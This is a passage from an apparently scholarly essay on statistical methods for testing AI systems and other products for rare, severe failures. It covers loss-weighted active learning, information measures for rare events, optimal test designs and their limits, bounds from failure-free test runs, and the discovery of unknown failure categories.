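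*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, every uncertainty measure that rewards honest forecasts corresponds to at least one loss function, and every suitable loss function yields such a measure. A developer who maximizes information gain has therefore chosen log loss, perhaps without realizing it. Log loss penalizes an error in the predicted chance of a deleted database no more than an equal error in the predicted chance of a typo.

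Consider a developer who must decide whether a person should approve each privileged operation, at a cost of 100 harm units per operation. Approval prevents all failures. The developer thinks the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, with equal probability. Finding out which is correct always yields one bit of information, but its value depends on the severity:

| Severity of one failure | Expected loss per operation without approval, at the higher and lower rate | Best policy before learning the rate | Value of learning the rate, per operation |
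|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 or 0.000001 | No approval | 0 |
| 10 million | 1,000 or 10 | Approval | 45 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 or 1,000 | Approval | 0 |

In the middle row, requiring approval means a loss of 100 whichever rate is correct. A developer who knew the rate would require approval half the time, losing 100, and skip it the other half, with an expected loss of 10. The average loss would be 55, which is 45 less than always requiring approval.

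The bottom row complicates the argument for neglect. A severity of one billion makes the expected harm a hundred times as large as in the middle row, but the test is worthless because the developer should require approval whatever the result. Expected harm alone therefore doesn't determine how many queries to use on a behavior, because the queries must also have some chance of changing what the developer does.

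### Putting severity into the loss

Calculating the value of a query exactly is usually impractical, because it means finding the best action separately for every possible result. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, identify a large family of losses for which a formula replaces the search:

ℓ(z, a) = w(z) · D(T(z), a).

The weight w(z) indicates how much accuracy matters when the true outcome is z, and T is an optional transformation of the outcome. D is a *Bregman divergence*, the gap between a convex function φ and its tangent. For single numbers, the gap at u from the tangent at a is D(u, a) = φ(u) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(u − a). Choosing φ(u) = u² gives squared error, and another choice of φ gives log loss.

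The best action is then the mean of T(z) after reweighting the beliefs by w, and the remaining loss is

h = w̄ · (mean of φ(T(z)) − φ(mean of T(z))).

Both means use the reweighted beliefs, and w̄ is the average weight under the original beliefs. For squared error, h is w̄ times the reweighted variance.

Weighting outcomes by their consequences can reverse the ranking of two kinds of request. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the unweighted variance is 0.0001 for a privileged operation and 0.0475 for an ordinary request. Suppose a privileged failure then counts 10,000 times as much as any other outcome. Under the reweighted beliefs, a privileged operation fails about half the time, so the reweighted variance is 0.25. Since w̄ is about 2, h rises to 0.5, more than ten times the figure for the ordinary request. The next query still need not be a privileged operation, because a query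 is worth only the part of h that it removes, and one test may remove very little.

Huang and colleagues first tested their approach on a function of one input, with three starting observations, 25 further queries and 25 runs. The weight grew exponentially with the output, so errors at high outputs counted most. They compared random queries with a rule that reduces the ordinary variance of predictions and another that reduces the weighted variance:

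| Query selection rule | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule did best on the loss it targeted. The weighted rule reduced the weighted error by about a third compared with the unweighted rule, but on ordinary squared error it did worse than random queries.

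The same pattern appeared on three real datasets, covering concrete, yacht hulls and property prices, when the weights favored accuracy at low outputs. On the property data, the researchers also tried *Linex* loss, which penalizes large overestimates much more than underestimates. This asymmetry resembles a safety problem in which overrating a system is worse than underrating it. The rules designed for squared error and for Linex each performed better on the loss they were designed for, often by a factor of about ten.

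In three classification problems, errors on two of the classes counted 50 times as much as errors on the rest. The weighted rule selected more examples from those two classes for labeling and achieved a lower weighted loss. Of the experiments, this one most resembles the case of rare, severe failures, but the resemblance is limited because a ratio of 50 to 1 is far smaller than 10 million to 1, and every run began with five labeled examples of each class.

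Huang and colleagues prove that weighting the loss is equivalent to keeping the loss unweighted and multiplying each outcome's prior probability by its weight, then rescaling. If the model assigns a failure zero probability, no weight can raise it, so starting without examples could make a large difference. The weights have to come from outside the method, from domain knowledge, an explicit cost model or the user's preferences.

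### Relevance without severity

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose another repair, *expected predictive information gain*, which keeps log loss but measures information about predictions instead. They use a constructed example to show that the opposite fault to neglect, wasting queries on odd inputs, has no upper limit.

The model expects nearby inputs to have similar outputs, with a correlation of exp(−d²) between points a distance d apart. Only predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 matter, but the M queries lie at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². When M = 10, the queries at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 are far enough apart that each provides about half a bit of information about the function, or five bits in total. But the output at the nearest query has a correlation of at most exp(−81) with any output in the region of interest. As M grows, the information about the model's parameters grows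 without bound, while the information about the predictions that matter falls to zero.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested their rule on a pool in which five of the ten handwritten digits were a tenth as common as the other five, although all ten were equally common in the target distribution. The rule beat both parameter information gain and random selection. In a follow-up, *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) found that the rule also beat random selection in cases where parameter information gain did not, and that its performance depended less on which neural network processed the images.

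A target distribution that favors rare inputs still leaves out severity, because log loss does not weight mistakes on a given input by how harmful they are. A developer could multiply each input's target share by the severity of failure on that input, but this works only if severity depends only on the input, since a harmless wrong answer and a dangerous one to the same question would get the same weight.

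### The case for all-purpose information

Supporters of information gain can reply that severity should be considered when making the decision, not when choosing queries. As Rossa and colleagues note, the best action depends on the data only through the updated beliefs. Someone who knows the failure rate of privileged operations can multiply it by any severity later, and repeat the calculation if the severity changes. Information about parameters is also useful for decisions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas queries chosen for one loss function may help only with that one.

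The table of squared errors above supports this reply. Using the unweighted rule when the weighted loss was right would make the error about 1.5 times as large as necessary, while using the weighted rule when the ordinary loss was right would make it 4.6 times as large. A developer with no idea which loss applied therefore had good reason to choose the unweighted rule on that problem.

However, focusing on one task doesn't always sacrifice general knowledge. Rossa and colleagues used simulated data to train a procedure for choosing queries together with one for making the final decision. Even when trained for a different task, their method often gained more information than earlier methods designed to maximize information gain. This is likely because information gain is hard to calculate, so the earlier methods only approximated it.

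When queries are limited, the precision lost by staying neutral depends on how many things there are to learn. Suppose a linear model has k separate features with equal signals, and a D-optimal design divides n queries evenly among them. Each parameter then has variance kσ²/n. If only one parameter turns out to matter, using all n queries on it would have given a variance of σ²/n, so the neutral design's typical error is √k times as large. The equivalence theorem implies that √k is also the worst-case ratio for any weighted sum of the parameters, and so for any total harm that adds up the parameters multiplied by their severities.

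With two features, ignoring severity raises the error by at most 41%. With 20 features, it can make the error 4.5 times as large as necessary, and with 1,000 features, 32 times. A neutral design is a reasonable precaution for a short list of behaviors, but it can greatly increase the error when the list is long and only a few of the behaviors could do serious damage.

An imperfect model is a bigger problem for the defense, because knowing the parameters helps with later decisions only if the parameters determine the outcomes. Bickford Smith and colleagues observe that parameters and predictions are closely linked in linear models, but many of a deep neural network's parameters can be redundant, so learning about them need not improve any prediction of interest. The link can also fail in a linear model with too few parameters. When ordinary and privileged requests share a single parameter,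 1,000 queries about ordinary requests estimate it with a typical error of only 0.03σ, and a developer who trusts the model will consider both kinds of request well understood. Severity weights don't help here, because they multiply the value of every query by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

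## How little a yes-or-no test reveals about a rare event

The second premise of the argument for neglect is that a query about an unlikely failure removes little uncertainty. This is true of the log-odds of failure, the scale that most statistical models of pass-or-fail results use, but not of the failure probability itself, which a given number of tests estimates more precisely when failures are rare. A rule may therefore lead to many tests of rare failures or almost none, depending on which scale it uses.

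### The information in one test

Suppose a test fails with probability p, and let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The *log-odds* of failure are η = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p = 0.5 and about −9.2 when p = 0.0001. The logarithm of the probability of the result is

yη − log(1 + e^η).

The log-likelihood of one test result y (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) has slope y − p with respect to the log-odds η, where p is the probability of the event. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope, so one test provides p(1 − p) units of information about the log-odds. That is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p = 0.0001, which is about 2,500 times less.

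Converting the information to another scale means multiplying it by the square of the rate at which the log-odds change along that scale. The log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p does, so the information about p is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the ranking reverses.

| Quantity to estimate | Information per test at p = 0.5 | Information per test at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of failure | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
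| log p | 1 | 0.0001 |
| p | 4 | 10,000 |
| arcsin √p | 4 | 4 |

On the last scale, every test is worth the same.

The row for p concerns absolute error, and the row for log p concerns relative error. After 10,000 tests, the typical error in the estimated probability is 0.005 when p = 0.5 and 0.0001 when p = 0.0001. The second error is 50 times smaller but as large as the failure probability itself. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 100(1 − p)/p tests, which is 100 for p = 0.5 and about a million for p = 0.0001.

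The small absolute error still matters because the failures are severe. In the table of expected harm, a privileged failure has a severity of 10 million and privileged operations make up 0.1% of traffic, so any error in p is multiplied by 10,000 in the estimate of harm per request. With 10,000 tests of each kind, the typical error in that estimate would be about 0.002 units for ordinary requests and 1.0 for privileged operations. Someone estimating total harm would therefore have good reason to keep testing privileged operations.

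### How the scale changes the choice of tests

Suppose the statistical model gives ordinary requests and privileged operations separate failure rates, which are in fact 5% and 1 in 10,000. The share of the budget that goes to privileged operations then depends on both the criterion and the scale:

| Criterion | Share when the parameters are log-odds | Share when the parameters are probabilities |
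|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 50% |
| A | 96% | 4% |
| E | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A-optimality gives more queries to whichever parameter is harder to estimate. On the log-odds scale, this is the rare failure, because each test provides so little information about it. Low information per query can therefore lead to more queries. Switching to the log-odds scale doesn't affect D-optimality, just as a change of units doesn't.

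Expected information gain doesn't depend on the scale either, but it does depend on the prior. If 100 ordinary runs have produced five failures and 100 privileged runs none, the standard prior behind the estimate (K + ½)/(N + 1) gives an expected gain of about 0.0069 bits from the next ordinary run and about 0.0052 bits, three-quarters as much, from the next privileged run. A privileged failure is unlikely but would triple the estimated rate. Under a rule that minimized the variance of the failure rate, the privileged run would be worth only a tenth as much as the ordinary one.

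The premise is more plausible when the developer is already confident that the failure is rare. If the prior for privileged operations were equivalent to another 10,000 clean runs, the next run would yield only about a hundredth as much information. The run's low value then comes from that confidence, which may be mistaken.

### Designs for a whole curve

Separate failure rates are only one possible model. Often testers can arrange situations along a scale, such as the speed of a projectile or the difficulty of a task, and assume that the chance of failure follows a *logistic curve*:

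p(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(α + βx)).

The parameters α and β set the curve's position and steepness. Each test of a moderately difficult task now also provides information about very easy tasks, where failures are rare.

Cui (2022), in *D-Optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, derives the D-optimal design. With half of the tests at each of two points, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to

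ω₁ω₂(x₁ − x₂)²,

where ω = p(1 − p) is the information in one test about the log-odds at its own point. Moving the points apart makes the slope easier to estimate, but moving them too far makes the results predictable. If the points have log-odds of −c and c, the best compromise maximizes cω. Setting the derivative to zero gives c·tanh(c/2) = 1, so c = 1.5434. The design tests where the failure probability is about 0.18 and 0.82.

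*Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews a proof that for any design on a logistic curve, some symmetric two-point design has at least as large a determinant. Two points are therefore enough, and *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) shows the same for the *probit curve*, which follows the cumulative normal distribution.

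A developer worried about a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 might choose a criterion aimed at that point. The criterion would minimize the variance of the estimated log-odds there, η₀ = −9.2. Suppose again that the tests are at log-odds of −c and c. The estimate at η₀ comes from extending the straight line through the two estimated log-odds. With the best division of n tests between the points, its variance is

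η₀²/(n·c²ω).

The target appears only in the numerator, so it has no effect on the best c. Maximizing c²ω gives c·tanh(c/2) = 2, or c = 2.40, which corresponds to failure probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.92. This holds for every target more extreme than those two values. The target affects only how the tests are divided between the two points. For a target of 1 in 10,000, about 63% go to the 0.08 point and 37% to the 0.92 point, and the split approaches one half as the target becomes more extreme. Neyer's *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs* gives the points for the probit curve as 0.058 and 0.942.

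Even a design aimed at the tail includes no tests there, because extrapolation requires far fewer. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million tests at the target, compared with about 19,000 under the tail-aimed design and about 25,000 under the D-optimal design. If the curve is right, ignoring the tail when choosing the design increases the number of tests needed by only about 30%.

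### If the curve is wrong

The savings depend on the assumption that the same curve holds from the middle to the tail. A logistic and a probit curve can both pass exactly through the two test points of the tail-aimed design, so no number of tests at those points could distinguish them. Yet at the input where the logistic curve gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the probit curve gives about 1 in 18 million.

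A small separate cause of failure would be almost as hard to detect. Suppose one case in 1,000 fails for a reason unrelated to difficulty. The failure rate at the lower test point would rise from 8.3% to 8.4%, a change smaller than the random error in 10,000 tests. The rate at the target, however, would rise from 1 to about 11 in 10,000.

Neyer gives physical reasons to expect such problems. A batch may contain defective units that no stimulus will set off, and their share need not follow the curve that describes the working units. Manufacturers also reject parts outside set limits, which cuts off the tails of a distribution that looks normal in the center. In some products, a stronger stimulus may make a response less likely.

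The test points depend on the assumed response curve. *Experimental Designs for Binary Data in Switching Measurements on Superconducting Josephson Junctions* (Karvanen et al.) uses an asymmetric curve, which moves the D-optimal points to about 0.23 and 0.93. The points also depend on α and β, the parameters the tests are supposed to measure. Khuri and colleagues call this the design dependence problem and consider it largely unresolved. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives an example in which a wrong guess makes the design point so extreme that, under the true parameters, the result is virtually certain and the test yields little information.

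### Explosives and armor

Engineers who test explosives and armor have faced these problems for decades. Neyer's example is the initiator that fires a car's air bag when a current heats a wire. Each initiator has its own threshold current, but testers can't find it by repeated trials, because a current too weak to fire the device may still alter it. They therefore test each one once and record whether it fired.

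Neyer published a D-optimal procedure for such tests in 1994. It first tries different currents until both results have occurred, then looks for an *overlap*, in which some device fires at a lower current than another device that fails to fire. Without an overlap, the data do not determine a unique best-fitting curve. Once it finds an overlap, the procedure re-estimates the curve after every result and chooses the current that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. Roediger (2020) says in *Gonogo* that a 2009 change to the US military standard MIL-STD-331 added an appendix on statistical methods for one-shot devices, and that a description of Neyer's procedure was planned for that appendix.

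The best-known alternative, 3pod, was designed with rare outcomes in mind. Wu and Tian (2014) proposed it in *Three-phase optimal design of sensitivity experiments*. It first searches for an overlap, then estimates the curve with D-optimal tests. In the last phase, it moves the stimulus up or down after each result, in shrinking steps, so that the tests gather around the target level. Wu's *A new procedure for sensitivity testing with two stress factors* lists typical targets as the levels at which 90%, 99% or 99.9% of items respond.

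Wu and Tian reported that 3pod outperformed existing procedures, including Neyer's. In a published commentary, Neyer and two colleagues replied that Wu and Tian's simulations had used a different algorithm from the one in Neyer's flow chart. Neyer concedes that the wording of the 1994 paper may have caused the confusion. Neyer then compared the methods in new simulations. The table gives the typical error in the estimated stimulus level, in standard deviations of the threshold. The ranges cover guesses of that standard deviation from half to four times its true value.

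| Method | 10% level, 40 tests | 1% level, 60 tests | 0.1% level, 80 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal after the initial search | 0.43–0.46 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.57–0.60 |
| Aimed at the target level | 0.33–0.36 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 3pod | 0.44–0.48 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.69–0.83 |
| Step-by-step approach only | 0.27–0.44 | 0.41–4.9 | 0.60–8.4 |

Methods that stayed near the middle of the curve estimated the 0.1% level more accurately than those that moved into the tail. Aiming at the target reduced the D-optimal method's error by only about an eighth. Approaching the tail step by step worked well with a good initial guess but failed badly with a poor one, because tests near the 0.1% level almost always give the same result and so provide little information for correcting the guess.

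But the simulations favored extrapolation because the thresholds followed the normal distribution that Neyer's analysis assumes. The step-by-step approach does not explicitly rely on that distribution. Neyer also copied the figures for 3pod and the step-by-step approach from Wu and Tian instead of rerunning those methods, and Neyer's procedure is sold as commercial software. The comparison shows how well extrapolation can work when the assumed curve is correct, but not how often that happens in practice.

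An armor study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research center, seems to point the other way. In *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*, Johnson, Freeman and colleagues simulated seven test methods to see how well they estimated the projectile speed that penetrates armor 10% of the time. They simulated 1,000 tests of each method under each of 48 combinations of conditions. Methods that fired mostly near the speed that penetrates 50% of the time gave estimates biased toward that speed, and two methods that approached the 10% speed directly had the least bias. Of the seven methods, 3pod was the most robust for estimating the speeds for several penetration probabilities at once.

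The two sets of results are compatible. Neyer notes that the best plan for target levels between 5.8% and 94.2% is to test at the target itself, and the step-by-step approach also did well in the table at 10%, which is within that range. The 0.1% level is far outside the range. Real armor tests rarely use more than 20 shots, so a test fired at the speed where 0.1% of shots penetrate would almost never produce a penetration.

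Extrapolation can also fail when the assumed family of curves is right. In *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling*, Broniatowski and Miranda (2021) looked for the stress at which an aircraft engine material has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. They simulated a standard method that raises the stress after each survival and lowers it after each failure. With 100 trials and normally distributed strengths, the method estimated the average strength to within about 6% but greatly overestimated the spread, and its estimate of the 1-in-1,000 stress was off by about 180%. With exponentially distributed strengths, the error was 40%.

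They propose reaching the tail in stages, by testing specimens modified so that each stage examines a more extreme part of the distribution. A probability of 1 in 1,000 then becomes a product of larger probabilities, such as three of 1 in 10. This requires either a way to produce specimens from the tail or a distribution whose tail keeps the same mathematical form.

Neyer calculates that without an assumed curve, estimating a probability of 0.1% to within 50%, with 90% confidence, takes about 10,000 tests, and notes that testers rarely run that many. Their estimates of extreme levels therefore depend strongly on the curve they assume and on their initial guesses.

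### Precision depends on the number of failures

The information about the log-odds from n tests is np(1 − p). When failures are rare, this is almost equal to np, the expected number of failures, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. A hundred failures give an error of about 10%, whether they come from 10,000 tests or a million.

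HaiYing Wang (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. As the dataset grows and the event becomes rarer, the variance of the estimated parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of records. Discarding most of the records without the event may therefore lose almost no precision.

For a feature with little effect on the failure rate, the variance of its estimated effect is proportional to 1/(number of failures) + 1/(number of passes). With 100 failures and a million passes, this sum is 0.0100. Keeping only 1,000 of the passes raises it to 0.0110, whereas discarding half the failures instead would raise it to 0.0200.

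Statisticians who select part of a large dataset for analysis therefore keep every rare event. Agassi, Keret and Gorfine (2024), in *Mastering Rare Event Analysis*, describe earlier methods that do this and extend the approach to logistic regression in which the event's share of the data stays small but does not shrink toward zero. Their methods sample the other records, giving more informative ones a higher chance of being included. An earlier method that doesn't keep every event works well on balanced data but is much less effective when one class is rare.

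This is strong evidence that variance minimization does not inherently neglect rare failures. Given a million scored runs, a variance-minimizing rule would keep every failure. But that rule chooses among runs whose results are already available, while a query selection rule must choose inputs before they are tested. At best, it can favor inputs that seem likely to produce failures, which requires a model that can recognize them.

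### What a clean record proves

A tester may only need to know that a failure rate is below some limit, which takes far fewer tests than measuring it. If every test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, while measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes a million tests. At the price per task that Shi and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, the 30,000 tests would cost about $43,000 to $56,000, and the million would cost about $1.4 million to $1.9 million.

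Each pass contributes very little, but a long series of passes can rule out a great deal of harm. After 1,000 clean tests of privileged operations, their expected harm could still be as high as 30 units per request received, compared with 0.045 for ordinary requests. Lowering that bound to 0.045 would take about 670,000 clean tests. A developer who stopped at 1,000 because the passes had become predictable would leave most of the possible harm unexamined.

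The 3/n rule also requires that the tests represent real use, that the system stays the same and that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Software engineers faced the limits of this approach when aircraft began to rely on computers for critical functions. A common target for these functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running in parallel.

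Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none. Models that project how reliability improves as engineers fix faults still need too much testing. Running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote would help if the programs failed independently, but confirming their independence at such low failure rates is just as infeasible.

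Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If someone initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then observes t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without a failure is only one half. Much greater confidence has to come from the prior, and so from evidence other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence, including good engineering practice, and judged that combining it with testing helps but still does not provide the confidence required.

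AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so if a program can score the results, they may be able to establish an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, or even 1 in a million, on an event's rate. If a person must judge each result, even 30,000 tests may be too many.

### Mimicking use or hunting for faults

If the aim is to fix failures, a tester can also look for them where they are most likely. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998) compared *operational testing*, which draws test cases as they would arise in real use, with *debug testing*, which probes for faults. They assumed that engineers remove every fault a test reveals, judged each method by the software's reliability afterwards, and found that neither was always better.

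A simple version of their model shows why. Let qᵢ be the chance that fault i causes a failure in one real use, and dᵢ the chance that one debug test reveals it. After T tests, the expected remaining failure probability is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ for operational testing and the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ for debug testing.

Suppose a program has a common fault, with q = 0.01, and a rare one, with q = 0.0001. Debug tests concentrate on unusual situations, so each one reveals the common fault with probability 0.001 and the rare one with probability 0.01. After 1,000 operational tests, the expected failure probability is about 0.00009, because the common fault is almost certainly gone. After 1,000 debug tests, it is about 0.0037, or 40 times as high, because the common fault has a 37% chance of surviving.

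Operational testing leaves fewer expected failures, but debug testing leaves less expected harm if the rare fault does 10,000 times as much harm per failure. The expected remaining harm per use is then about 0.9 after operational testing and 0.004 after debug testing.

Debug testing makes it harder to estimate how safe a system is. Its test cases don't represent real use, so a run without failures does not support the 3/n bound. A tester can still get a valid estimate by reweighting the results, as importance sampling does, but only if the tester knows how much more often each case appeared in the tests than it would in use.

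## Failures that the statistical model leaves out

The third premise of the argument for neglect is that a failure absent from the data does not register as uncertain. This depends on whether the statistical model has a separate parameter for the kind of request that fails.

### A trigger without a parameter

In the table of expected harm, one privileged operation in 10,000 fails. Suppose all of these failures have the same trigger, a database name written in an unusual format. The trigger appears in one privileged request in 10,000, and whenever it does, the assistant deletes the wrong database. If a tester runs 1,000 privileged operations chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the trigger and all 1,000 pass.

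The value of testing a triggered request next depends on the statistical model. The figures below use the standard prior that gives the estimate (K + ½)/(N + 1).

| Statistical model | Estimated failure rate with the trigger | Expected information from one triggered request |
|---|---|---|
| One failure rate for all privileged operations | 0.05% | 0.0005 bits |
| A separate failure rate for triggered requests | 50% | 0.44 bits |

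Neither model is given the true rate, which is 100%. Under the model with a separate rate, testing a triggered request has about 800 times the expected information gain of testing another ordinary privileged one, so a rule that maximizes information gain would test the trigger immediately. Under the single-rate model, both kinds of request have the same tiny expected gain, so the rule would pick a triggered one only by chance.

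Observing the failure once would raise the single-rate model's estimate to 0.15% for every privileged operation, so triggered requests would still rank no higher than the rest. A person who read the failed run might notice the odd database name and add a parameter for it, but the rule does not prompt anyone to do so.

*D-CALM* (2023) describes the same problem for text classifiers and adds that choosing queries in large batches can make it worse. Rules that account for the risk of a decision can also search too narrowly. In *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), one such rule concentrated its queries in small regions, and one class grew to about 80% of the labeled data.

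### Searching for unknown categories

*Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) compares how quickly different rules find categories that nobody has listed. Its motivating example is an astronomer with a huge set of sky images. Current theory explains 99.9% of the objects, and 99% of the remainder are uninteresting oddities such as satellite trails, so only one object in 100,000 is worth finding.

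They illustrate the difficulty with 2,000 points that form an X and 100 points that form a small circle. The learner fits two bell-shaped clusters to the unlabeled points. It places one cluster on each arm of the X and absorbs the circle into one of them. A person then labels the 35 points that a rule selects, the learner refits its clusters, and the cycle repeats. Pelleg and Moore compared several rules:

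- Low likelihood selects the points that fit the whole model worst. These lie at the tips of the X. The circle lies closer in and fits tolerably well, so the rule reaches it only after using up the outliers.
- Ambiguity selects the points whose cluster membership is most uncertain. It asks for many neighboring points on the boundary between the two arms, which teach the learner very little.
- A mixed rule alternates between low likelihood and ambiguity, and also misses the circle.
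- Interleaving, their own proposal, takes each cluster in turn and selects the points that fit worst among those assigned to it. Two of its points fell inside the circle, and those two labels were enough for the next fit to classify every point correctly.

In the full experiments, interleaving also used a background cluster spread evenly over the whole space, and nominated 20 points from it for every one from each other cluster. Pelleg and Moore scored a rule by the share of classes from which the person had seen at least one example, because they assumed that one example is often enough to recognize a category.

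| Data | Records | Classes | Smallest class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clusters | 10,000 | 10, plus noise | about 0.1% | Interleaving found every class within 250 labels |
| Space shuttle readings | 43,500 | 7 | 0.01% | Interleaving took 5 rounds to find every class, low likelihood 11 |
| Abalone measurements | 4,177 | 20 | 0.34% | Random choice did best in the long run |
| Network connections | 50,000 | 19 | 0.002% | Interleaving and the mixed rule tied for best |
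| Sky survey | 1,439,526 | 7 | 0.002% | Interleaving reached the smallest class after about 250 labels |

The smallest class in the sky survey had 24 members, so finding one by random sampling would have taken about 58,000 labels on average. Pelleg and Moore estimated that finding a very rare anomaly typically takes an hour or two of combined human and computer time.

Ambiguity did worse than random choice on the simulated data and very poorly on the abalone data. It selects only points that could belong to several existing clusters, and such points rarely belong to a cluster the learner hasn't discovered. Ambiguity is close to the rule that Silcock and Löwe tested, which favors items with predicted probabilities near 0.5. Random choice probably did well on the abalone data because the measurements are very noisy and no class is extremely rare (the smallest makes up one record in 300).

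Selecting uncertain examples can still turn up new kinds of behavior. The classifiers in *Active Learning of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2021) had only two classes, vehicles passing on the left and on the right, but the unlabeled data also included vehicles cutting in. Both query rules selected several rare forms of cutting in, such as a double cut-in. The study was preliminary, but it gives a plausible explanation, which is that once a classifier labels the known classes with high confidence, examples that resemble neither may be the most uncertain ones left.

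In all of these successes, the new category differed from the others in something the data recorded. The rare galaxies, for example, had unusual shapes and sizes. If the astronomers had recorded only brightness, and the rare galaxies had been of average brightness, interleaving could not have singled them out.

Much of the later work on rare categories assumes an easier starting point. Kothawade and Ghosh (2022) observe in *Active Data Discovery* that most methods begin with some labeled examples of the rare category. Their own method needs none, and they report gains over existing rules of roughly 10–15% on unknown classes and 5–7% on unknown subgroups. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning* (2025) defines a harder problem, in which the pool also contains irrelevant data and the number of undiscovered categories is unknown. *FunnelAL* (2026) is among the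 latest methods for discovering a single class.

### Queries spent on noise

A label can be uncertain because the model lacks data or because the label is random, and more queries correct only the first kind of uncertainty. *Catastrophic Failures of Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (2021) found that most of the common query selection rules for neural networks strongly prefer noisier data, even when the images are solid blocks of color with random labels.

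A fuller study by Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, measured how much of the labeling budget went to examples with random labels. These made up 80% of the pool, and each rule selected 1,000 examples to label in each of ten rounds. The table gives the share of selected images that were clean, for a standard set of small photographs.

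| Query selection rule | Noise: solid black images | Noise: solid colors | Noise: one class with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Lowest confidence | 10% | 47% | 11% |
| Closest top two labels | 22% | 5% | 11% |
| Parameter information gain | 81% | 19% | 12% |
| Diversity | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The row for information gain is surprising because, in theory, this criterion ignores noise, since a random label reveals nothing about the parameters. But this works only if the model already predicts that the label is random. Information gain did well on identical black images but worse than random choice on ordinary photographs with random labels, perhaps because a network takes longer to learn that those labels are random. On pictures of house numbers with the same kind of noise, the final accuracy was 54% with random queries, 43% with information gain and 66% with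 diversity.

The diversity rule chooses images that the network represents differently from those already chosen, so it soon stops selecting near-copies. Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that the rule worked so well partly because their noise contained few distinct images. Further training on images that the network already classified with confidence also helped, raising the lowest-confidence rule's share of clean images in the last column from 11% to 88%.

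Human judgements of AI answers also contain noise, as the disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians shows. A rule that wrongly treats such disagreement as a lack of data could keep requesting opinions on the same contested answers, leaving fewer queries for finding both common and rare failures.

### Informative queries under a wrong model

The more closely a design follows a model, the harder it can be to notice that the model is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to data that follow the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². The inputs the line would be used on were spread evenly between −4 and 4. For a straight line, the most informative queries are at the two ends of that range. Many queries there would produce the line y = −7 + 2x, which matches the curve at both ends but is off by 8 in the middle. Its average squared error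 over the range is about 34, six times that of the best straight line. The results at the ends would not reveal this error because they would fit the line perfectly.

In simulations with ten queries per run, choosing queries by information gain and choosing them at random led to similar errors when the model was right. When the model was wrong, information gain did worse, and its results varied widely. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) also illustrates that unrepresentative data are harmless under a correct model but damaging under a wrong one.

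Tang and colleagues divide the average squared error into three parts. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the best predictor the model allows, and f̂ the predictor learned from the queries. Then

error = average of (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄).

The first average is the error from using the wrong model, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second is the error from learning the wrong version of that model. The third is positive when the two errors are in the same direction, which the researchers call *amplification*, and negative when they partly cancel.

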